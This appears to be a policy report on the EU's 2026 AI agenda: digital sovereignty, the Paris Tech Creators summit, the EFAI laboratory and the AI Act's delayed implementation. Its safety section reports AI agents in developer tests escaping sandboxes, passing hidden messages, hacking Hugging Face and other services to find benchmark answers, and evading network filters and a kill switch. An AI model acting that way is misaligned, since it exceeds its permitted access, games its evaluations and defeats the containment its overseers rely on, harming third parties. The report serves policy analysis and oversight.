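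The Irish government supports technological sovereignty in a looser sense. According to NewsIreland.EU, Niamh Smyth, Ireland's minister for AI, said in 2025 that Europe could shape its digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation" and to trusted partners. She said this before the June cut-off, which made it harder to assume that a trusted partner would always keep its services available. But her point was partly about Ireland's own experience with American companies, which have employed people there through many disputes between Brussels and Washington.

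While some in Ireland saw the EU's plans as a threat, the Irish Times' *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026), a comment article, welcomed the Commission's June package as a move away from defensive regulation. In October, AFP reported that the EU hoped to learn from Ireland's welcome for data centre operators, despite growing local criticism (Boursorama's *L'UE veut s'inspirer de l'Irlande pour accélérer dans la course à l'IA* (2026)). This model can produce a lot of computing power quickly, but it would do little for Macron's aim because American companies own most of the large data centres in Ireland.

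Ireland could not block a purchasing law alone, since ministers can usually pass one by a qualified majority. That requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, which must together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Ireland's presidency let it influence the timing and wording of a proposal, but only until Lithuania took over in January 2027.

Sweden and several other northern countries have long favoured open markets as well. At the leaders' retreat in February 2026, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was sceptical of any "buy European" policy that simply protected European businesses. Small, rich countries that export much of what they make have more to lose from a trade dispute than from buying foreign software. They also worry that large countries will decide which sectors are strategic to suit their own companies.

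Germany is somewhere in between. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has accepted a purchasing preference for a few critical sectors but favors the slogan "Made with Europe", which leaves room for trading partners outside the EU. German carmakers and machine builders sell heavily in the United States, while SAP and Siemens would benefit from a preference at home. The Netherlands used to be one of the more reliable defenders of free trade. Its decision to host the Paris meeting with France suggests that it now accepts a larger role for governments in technology, but not necessarily a purchasing preference.

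#### Green's "all-of-the-above strategy"

James Green of the Centre for European Reform told AFP that the EU needed "an all-of-the-above strategy" on AI, eNCA reported. He said the EU should make it more profitable to develop AI in Europe, gain enough leverage to secure access to the best foreign models, encourage responsible use across the economy, and limit harm through regulation and international partnerships.

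These aims can support one another. A hospital that uses an American model today learns how to use AI, and may be a better customer for a European model later. A capable European developer also gives the EU some bargaining power, because American suppliers have more reason to keep serving customers who can easily switch.

But a European preference can bring Green's aims into conflict. If it makes good AI more expensive, businesses and public services may adopt it more slowly, and if it angers Washington, access to American models may become less secure. Spending on all four parts could also leave too little for a frontier model, which needs a large, concentrated investment. Green's list is a sensible description of what the EU wants, but governments would still have to choose between aims that compete for the same money.

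A reasonable compromise would limit the preference to services a country could not do without for a few weeks, such as those that keep hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces running. Other buyers could choose whatever works best. European developers would get some dependable customers, and the extra cost would stay fairly small. Mistral might find that market too small to pay for a frontier model, and Ireland might still object if the rules excluded American subsidiaries.

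### What the Paris meeting produced

Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the "Tech Creators" summit at the Élysée Palace on 2 December, after a joint meeting of their governments. The name refers to a group of large European technology companies. Seven of them (Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) had earlier published an appeal, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, which called Europe's loss of competitiveness "a crisis largely of our own making". BMW was the eighth company at the summit, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026).

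France and the Netherlands had already called for cooperation between companies and "willing countries" in a joint statement in September (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). A smaller group of countries does not need the agreement of all 27 governments, so this is one practical answer to Macron's demand for faster decisions. But the group does need its own money, because the EU budget is still subject to the usual negotiations.

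The eight companies promised to work together on a set of projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* described four of them:

| Companies | Project |
|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | New European computing capacity for advanced AI models |
| BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML | Large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI to help develop low-emission aircraft |
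| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for designing vehicles and testing their safety |

Mistral takes part in three of the four. The French presidency estimated that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economic output by 2030–2035. That would be about 0.8% of the EU's present output, a very large effect for eight companies. The estimate is an upper limit and comes from one of the meeting's hosts, so it is weak evidence of what the projects are likely to achieve.

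The meeting also attracted about 30 projects from 80 other companies, worth more than €3 billion in total, or about €100 million each on average. They are small compared with Macron's €50 billion, but they may be more useful to ordinary manufacturers than another large data centre.

#### A joint research laboratory

The most concrete result was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a plan for a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The seven governments and the Commission will combine public computing capacity with private investment. The official announcement presents EFAI as a laboratory, although Hürriyet Daily News described it as a way to foster start-ups.

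Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of more than €1 billion and says the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The higher figure probably includes the value of the public computing time.

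The €800 million comes to €160 million a year, which can pay for a good research group but not for a competitor to the leading American developers. Mistral raised almost four times as much in September. The laboratory could still be worthwhile if it tries methods that need less computing power, or trains researchers who would otherwise leave for California. As a non-profit, it may share its results more freely than Mistral would, although neither announcement makes clear who could use its models.

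#### What remained a request

The French presidency also published a joint appeal, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), with a section on the conditions European projects need to succeed. The appeal is separate from the AI safety commitment Macron had promoted in November. Like the Dublin discussion, it created no law or EU spending.

Macron ended the meeting by saying that Europeans were convinced "we can win this race". In *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, González (2026) presented the gathering as a response to Europe's loss of competitiveness. Von der Leyen was more cautious and said investment should go where dependence is most dangerous. Her approach would favour cloud services and access to advanced models over areas such as AI for aircraft design, since Europe already has Airbus, one of the world's two leading aircraft manufacturers.

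## Why was AI safety on the leaders' agenda?

Safety was on the agenda largely because AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 without anyone telling them to. Stanciuc wrote that the summit followed "a year of incidents involving rogue AI agents".

Several of the leaders had already said publicly that these incidents worried them. On 21 September, von der Leyen and leaders from eight EU countries, including Martin and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a joint statement with colleagues from other continents. According to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), the signatories had recently seen AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

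### What reporters meant by "rogue"

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a computer. Reporters generally called an agent "rogue" when it did something its developer had not asked for or allowed.

Experts disagreed about whether to call AI agents "rogue". In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, during a test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and not malicious goals. He told Scientific American, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable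 way to do the task.

Juhan Lepassaar, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a view closer to Woodward's. He said that AI agents repeatedly plan, act and adjust until they reach a goal set by people, and that problems arise when people give them too much freedom or leave loopholes in their instructions, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026). The week before, researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control, a description Lepassaar considered inaccurate.

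Lepassaar is right that none of this requires a conscious machine, but he makes the problem sound easier than it is. OpenAI had blocked its agents' internet access and they got around the block, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. Capable agents are also good at finding loopholes that developers haven't thought of and so can't close.

When an AI agent leaves a company's own test environment, the company has to stop it. These incidents differ from cyberattacks in which a criminal or a government uses an agent as a tool, because in those attacks the agent does what its user wants and the police have somebody to look for.

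Ireland had other security problems in the days before the summit. Hackers interfered with the refrigeration systems of 13 SuperValu supermarkets, and hoax bomb threats disrupted Ryanair flights, schools and the national broadcaster, RTÉ. Carolan reported that Irish officials feared a link with the country's EU presidency, so they suspected people rather than runaway AI agents. The attacks made security more pressing in Dublin, but they are weak evidence about whether AI developers can control their systems.

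### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account of the July incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no access to the internet.

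A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the incident. Agents running on it found weaknesses in an internal software service, and used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then searched for the answers to the test. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data and login details.

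The agents were cheating on a test. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted as correct, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found the answer. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on.

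OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the internal service failed in early July, the people who repaired it did not know how significant the failure was, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways through. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until the 19th, and the company took another day to connect the two. It then stopped the tests, restricted access to the model and told Hugging Face.

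The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. It was still checking whether partners or customers had lost data when Scientific American reported on the breach. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that the agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

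OpenAI published a good deal that embarrassed it, though a company describing its own failure has reasons to choose its words carefully. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own investigation on the same day. Outside experts criticised the precautions more than the test itself. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called such testing "totally normal" but said OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment.

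### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests in July and August and disclosed three incidents, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in Beijing Business Today (北京商报). The models involved included Mythos 5, which the US government had withdrawn from foreigners in June. The models had reached real companies' servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

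The Chinese report misleadingly calls these incidents escapes. The tests ran at an outside partner, where somebody had set up the network wrongly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models had internet access by accident and did not technically break out. Lepassaar's explanation fits this case much better than OpenAI's. A model in a hacking exercise may also have no good way to tell a practice target from a real one. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

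### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got onto the internet. It was being trained to search for information and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. But it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, Beijing Business Today reported. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alarm led anyone to investigate. OpenAI rated the new incident less severe than the earlier ones.

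OpenAI nevertheless stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. In its "safety case", the written argument for why the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When this proved false, the company could no longer rely on the rest of the argument, even though the model had done little harm. ChatGPT users noticed nothing, because the pause covered only internal work.

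OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after the July incident and tightened its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that those upgrades had proved insufficient. A kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model escaped even though its training had penalised it for this kind of escape. OpenAI decided not to restart the run. In November it said that its frontier training no longer had live internet access, and that it could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

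On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers want persistent agents, but persistence had kept the July agents working on tasks they couldn't solve. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

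Some stories went beyond the evidence. In September the American politician Andrew Yang repeated an anonymous laboratory head's view that the July agents might have left instructions for copying themselves around the internet. OpenAI did not confirm this. Its published research showed malicious instructions spreading from one agent to another only in simulations, Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported.

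### What Hinton told the leaders

Hinton helped to invent the methods behind these systems. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which is still used to train nearly all neural networks. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he and two of his students built an image-recognition program that beat its rivals by such a wide margin that most of the field switched to neural networks. He joined Google in 2013 and left in 2023, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

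The session in Dublin was closed, so there is no public record of what he told the leaders about security, jobs and rights, the topics eNCA had listed for him, or of whether he asked for a particular law or for slower development.

He did speak publicly around the time of the summit. The day after it, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI.

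That warning depends on people losing control of AI. The incidents of 2026 show that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents for days, but they are much weaker evidence that humanity would be "toast" as a result. The July agents were trying to pass a test, often got in each other's way, and stopped being a threat soon after OpenAI noticed them. Someone who shares Hinton's fear would reply that more capable systems will be harder to notice and stop. The Commission took that possibility seriously enough to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

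### Should developers slow down?

In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models. She cited their disruptive potential and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

"Pacing" is a vaguer word than "pausing". OpenAI uses it to mean holding back a model's capabilities, when necessary, until the safeguards are good enough. That could mean a later release, a smaller training run or a temporary stop. Axios called it the "more anodyne term" and noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. This vagueness is politically useful because people who would never agree to a general pause can still sign a letter about pacing.

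#### The case for slowing down

The American company heads argued that their safeguards were not ready. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that companies could not yet adequately control the most capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a moderate slowdown, which Altman supported.

After the escape in July, OpenAI had strong reason to prevent another and spent weeks trying, but a model still found a gap in its defences in September. This supports the argument for more time if models' abilities are improving faster than a well-funded company can repair its defences.

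A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. In September Altman therefore told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, although agreement would be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Competitors that agree to hold back a product also risk breaking competition law, which is one reason they might need governments to take part.

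There are grounds to suspect OpenAI's motives. A slowdown suits companies that are already ahead, and OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It had less to lose from a pause when it couldn't serve all its customers anyway. But OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its annual developer conference, a bad time to have no new model to show, so it is hard to see the delay as purely a marketing exercise.

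#### Mistral's case for pressing ahead

Mistral rejected the American calls for a slowdown and urged Europe to move faster, eNCA reported. A slowdown could preserve the lead of the companies that proposed it and leave Europe with the "leftovers" Mensch had warned about. It would also do little for safety if only Europeans followed it, because the agents that escaped in 2026 came from American laboratories.

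Von der Leyen's call was about frontier models, and Mistral's models trail the frontier. If the leading American developers slowed down and Mistral did not have to, Mistral would have a rare chance to catch up. Its real worry may be the conditions that could come with a slowdown, such as compulsory outside testing. Those would cost a small company proportionally more, and they would start to apply just as Mistral reached the frontier.

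Mistral's habit of releasing models for anyone to download makes testing more important. OpenAI could lock away its research model in July because it had the only copies. Nobody could do that with a downloadable model of similar ability, and OpenAI expects such models soon. Mistral could fairly answer that this also weakens the case for a pause, because a few companies pausing for some months cannot prevent everybody else from building equally capable models.

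On balance, the evidence is strong for delaying a particular model when its developer has found a problem it can't yet fix. It is weaker for slowing the whole industry, because that would require a way to check that companies in the United States and China were complying, and nobody had one by the time of the summit.

#### Where the European leaders stood

Von der Leyen wanted slower frontier development in September and at least €500 billion of European investment in November. These positions are compatible because most of the money would go to things that Europe lacks and others already have. But if the plan worked and a European company reached the frontier, the EU would have to slow down a company it had helped to fund. For now the EU can only set conditions for selling American laboratories' models in Europe, not control how fast the laboratories train them.

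In the statement they signed five days after her speech, she and the other leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels. They did not ask for a slowdown. These requests are easier for a government to support than a slowdown would be, because they don't require it to give up anything its own companies are building.

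Macron was not an original signatory, but France hosted the Paris Call, a set of voluntary safety commitments, four days before the summit. In an open letter to the European Council, The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to go further and back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada had proposed. According to Uuk, Virkkunen said after the summit that Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face were likely to recur.

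### What Estonia and Finland asked for

Estonia and Finland made a more modest request in a letter before the summit, asking Europe to "establish EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", eNCA reported. They also called for "developing advanced AI and governing it responsibly", so they took neither side in the argument over pace.

Estonia and Finland both border Russia and take this sort of planning seriously. Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and hosts NATO's cyber defence centre. Helsinki has a European centre for countering hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage and disinformation. Their prime ministers had signed the September statement, and Finland joined the Paris commitments on 9 November, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

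The request leaves open what counts as serious and who would respond. The EU could copy some of its existing emergency systems. After the Chernobyl disaster, it set up a system for governments to warn each other quickly about radiation emergencies. It also has a network of national officials who coordinate the response to large cyberattacks, and a reserve of private cybersecurity firms that governments can call in.

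A similar arrangement for AI would probably start with a contact point that victims and developers can reach at any hour. This might have helped in July, when Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. If somebody had asked the main AI developers on 16 July whether their systems could be responsible, OpenAI might have found the agents before they took control of one of its research clusters on the 19th. The contact point could also make sure victims hear about an attack. Two of the companies in Anthropic's tests did not know they had been attacked.

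Next, investigators would need the developer's records of what the agent did, and most of those records are in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, and the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. But in an emergency, a questionnaire sent months later would come too late. To respond in time, the EU would need experts on call and an advance agreement with the laboratories about what they will hand over in the first few hours.

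Someone must also be able to stop the agent. If it runs on its developer's computers, a phone call to the developer may be enough. But if it runs on a downloadable model copied to rented servers in several countries, cloud companies and internet providers would have to disconnect it, much as they do with networks of hijacked computers today. Governments could rehearse this with them, as they do for cyberattacks.

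In the first hours, a company hacked by an AI agent needs mostly the same help as any other victim, which is an argument against creating another European emergency body. But the agent's developer may be able to switch it off and explain what it was doing. The cheapest solution may therefore be to bring AI developers into the existing cyber network.

Estonia's government also proposed a law of its own, an "agent code" that would link an AI agent to a person in a shared register so that the authorities could check on whose behalf it was acting. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gave the example of an agent that buys a flight with its user's credit card. The first version would have let people and companies register several agents, but the government limited this to one agent per person to begin with. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals, according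 to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

The register might help settle a dispute over who has to pay for a ticket, but it would not have helped with the agents at Hugging Face, which used other people's login details and had no reason to carry a code.

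## How far have EU countries put the AI Act into effect?

When the leaders met in Dublin, 16 of the 27 EU countries had still not formally named the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. The Commission itself supervises the most capable models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026, but it has few staff for this work. Many of the Act's most demanding requirements don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July.

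### How the Act works

The Act regulates AI mainly by use, with stricter rules for systems that could do people more harm.

| Level | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; collecting faces from the internet for a recognition database | Bans the practice |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; credit scoring; AI in medical devices | Requires risk management, good data, records, human oversight and a check before sale |
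| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters; video games | Adds almost no duties |

High-risk systems fall into two groups with different deadlines. The first covers uses that the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, but its provider must still register it. The second group covers AI used as a safety component in products that already need outside checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

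General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules because nobody knows in advance what customers will use them for. Developers must document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

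A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for that last duty. Developers that signed it should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI might therefore argue that it had no legal duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because it never meant to release the model that was mainly responsible. The Commission has still asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the 2026 incidents. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

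The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. In July 2026 the EU also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's offices, order access and impose fines. A hospital or employer that uses someone else's system still answers to its national authority.

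### What the "digital omnibus" postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Parliament approved the part on AI on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and ministers approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

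The postponed dates below come from the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The others come from the original Act.

| Date | What starts | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; staff training in AI | Weaker training duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities | None |
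| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine model developers; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; machine-readable marks on the output of new AI generators | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Marks on the output of generators already on sale before August; two new bans | Marks postponed by four months; bans added |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
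| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | None |

The EU rolled back almost nothing that was already in force, though *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, concludes that it rolled back nothing. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but they now only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

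The two new bans cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they use the system for that purpose. The EU added the bans after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of such images in the winter of 2025–26.

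Some effects of the postponement will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same model, so it is enough to have one unit on the market by then. A company could therefore put a hiring program on sale in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Most AI software changes often, so many of these exemptions will probably lapse fairly soon. They could last longer for AI inside machines and devices, which manufacturers redesign less often.

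The Commission also has work to do before the new dates. By August 2027 it must publish guidance for manufacturers and decide where existing product laws give equal protection. Uuk reported that the Commission is also consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template that some users of high-risk AI will need to assess its effect on people's rights. Technical standards were late the first time, and a second delay would bring calls for another postponement.

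### Which governments were late

The Act gave governments until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. These include market surveillance authorities, which investigate AI systems on sale and in use, and notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify AI systems. The Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen theirs by November 2026. Ten more had made provisional decisions that still needed adoption. The Politico report of missed AI safety goals that 陈 relayed just before the summit was about these 16 countries.

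It is hard to say exactly which countries are on time, as reports on Denmark show. In January 2026, Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) listed Denmark with Italy, Spain and Ireland among the countries making significant headway. But in August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor, which left people without a Danish route for complaints. Both reports may be right, because Denmark passed a law in 2025 that named authorities for the first bans but probably needed another for the chatbot and deepfake rules that started in August 2026.

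The Act also requires governments to give the authorities they name enough money and expert staff. Ireland has spread the job over 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). This has some advantages, because a financial regulator already knows how banks lend and a medicines regulator knows how hospitals buy equipment. However, each authority needs people who understand AI, who are scarce and expensive. Citizens may also struggle to work out where to send a complaint.

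Progress on regulatory sandboxes is less clear. These are supervised environments where a company can test a new system, with advice from the regulator, before selling it. Spain chose 12 high-risk projects for its pilot in 2025. The original Act required every country to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the omnibus revised the sandbox rules a few days before that date. 陈 reported missed goals for the authorities and the gigafactory paperwork, but not for the sandboxes. Officials from the member countries were still comparing their experiences with sandboxes and market surveillance when they met on 18 November (Uuk).

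### What the delay changes in practice

The missing national authorities have little to do with the agents that escaped in 2026, because the AI Office oversees frontier models directly and can question OpenAI whether or not Austria has a supervisor. In the Politico report, "safety" mostly means protecting workers, customers and citizens from AI that others use on them.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But workers in countries that still lack an authority have no AI regulator to complain to. Data protection authorities and courts can act under other laws, but they can't impose the Act's fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

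A government's delay in putting the Act into effect also hurts honest companies, because a small firm that isn't sure whether its product counts as high-risk has nobody in its own country to ask. If the firm needs a certificate, it can go to an approved organisation in another EU country, so the delay does not shut it out of the market.

The largest consequence so far is the postponement of the high-risk dates. The European Union's regulation moving them cites two main reasons, that the standards were late and that the national authorities were too. Governments missed their own deadline and then, as lawmakers, used that failure to justify giving companies more time. Some postponement was probably unavoidable by the summer of 2026, since a company can't sensibly prepare for checks that nobody has defined. But the new dates reduce the pressure on the late governments, when more was needed to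 put the Act into effect.

The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law. Such cases often take years, and a government can usually end one by naming an authority at the last moment. Publishing a list of late governments, as the Commission in effect did before Dublin, takes less effort and may work nearly as well.

### Red tape and safeguards in Dublin

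Stanciuc described the Dublin agenda as "competitiveness first: funding, red tape, and guardrails." The leaders discussed red tape and guardrails in private. Afterwards, von der Leyen said her goals for AI included clear rules that people can trust.

The sharpest dispute over red tape had already peaked in the spring. Merz, the German chancellor, wanted easier rules for industrial AI because other EU laws already cover many of the products. Siemens complained to Politico of "double regulation". The Parliament wanted a range of products to be regulated by their own safety laws instead of directly by the Act, but ministers resisted. One round of talks broke down over this question at about two in the morning, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

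Four months before the Dublin summit, the compromise gave Merz part of what he wanted by moving the AI rules for machinery, but not for other products, into the machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028, so makers of industrial robots will still have to meet them, but under one law instead of two. For medical devices, toys and other products, the Commission may lift particular duties that duplicate existing ones.

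### Do the rules hold European companies back?

Critics of the Act think the omnibus did far too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time. Many companies did want more time. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including the heads of Mistral and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to decide who gets a loan, welcomed the postponement.

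Complying can be expensive for a small company. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000–7,000 to make compliant and another €3,000–7,500 to check, or 5–9% of its value in total. According to the study behind those estimates, a company that has never had a formal quality-management system could need a further €193,000–330,000 to set one up. Siemens can spread that cost over hundreds of products, but a start-up with one product can't. The omnibus helps by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system, which the original Act reserved for the very smallest. Firms slightly too large to count as medium-sized can now also use the simplified form for technical documents that was already available to smaller ones.

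The Act is a poor explanation for Europe's lag in frontier models. Its high-risk duties have not yet applied, and the United States was far ahead before the EU agreed on the law. American developers must also follow the Act when they sell in Europe. Pending rules can deter investors, and a European start-up usually faces them from its first customers, while an American one can grow at home first. These disadvantages are real but look small beside the gaps in money and computing power. When the German search company Ecosia dropped Mistral's models in October, it complained about their quality and repeated technical problems (陈).

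The use of AI within Europe supports the same conclusion. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones. Both countries have the same AI Act, so skills, money and the kinds of companies in each country must account for most of the difference.

### Or does the EU enforce them too weakly?

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, defended the Act despite Washington's opposition to international rules, arguing that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. This is plausible, because a hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if somebody competent has checked it. There is good evidence that Europeans want rules. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 84% said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy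 and ensure transparency. Evidence that the Act has made anyone buy more AI is harder to find, and there can't be much while its main checks are still to come.

Trust also depends on enforcement. The AI Office had more than 100 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's new powers began. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase this to 160 by 2030, and predicts that until then enforcement will be selective and start mainly from complaints. The omnibus calls for enough permanent expert staff but gives no number, and it leaves funding to the long-term budget, which the leaders have not yet agreed.

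The AI Office has so few staff that it has to rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. The open letter that The Future Society and others sent to the leaders called this a central weakness. Its signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about, for example, computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argued that this would also help European companies. It could help them if it made larger rivals spend as much on safety as the law intends, but Mistral would face the same inspectors once its models were powerful enough.

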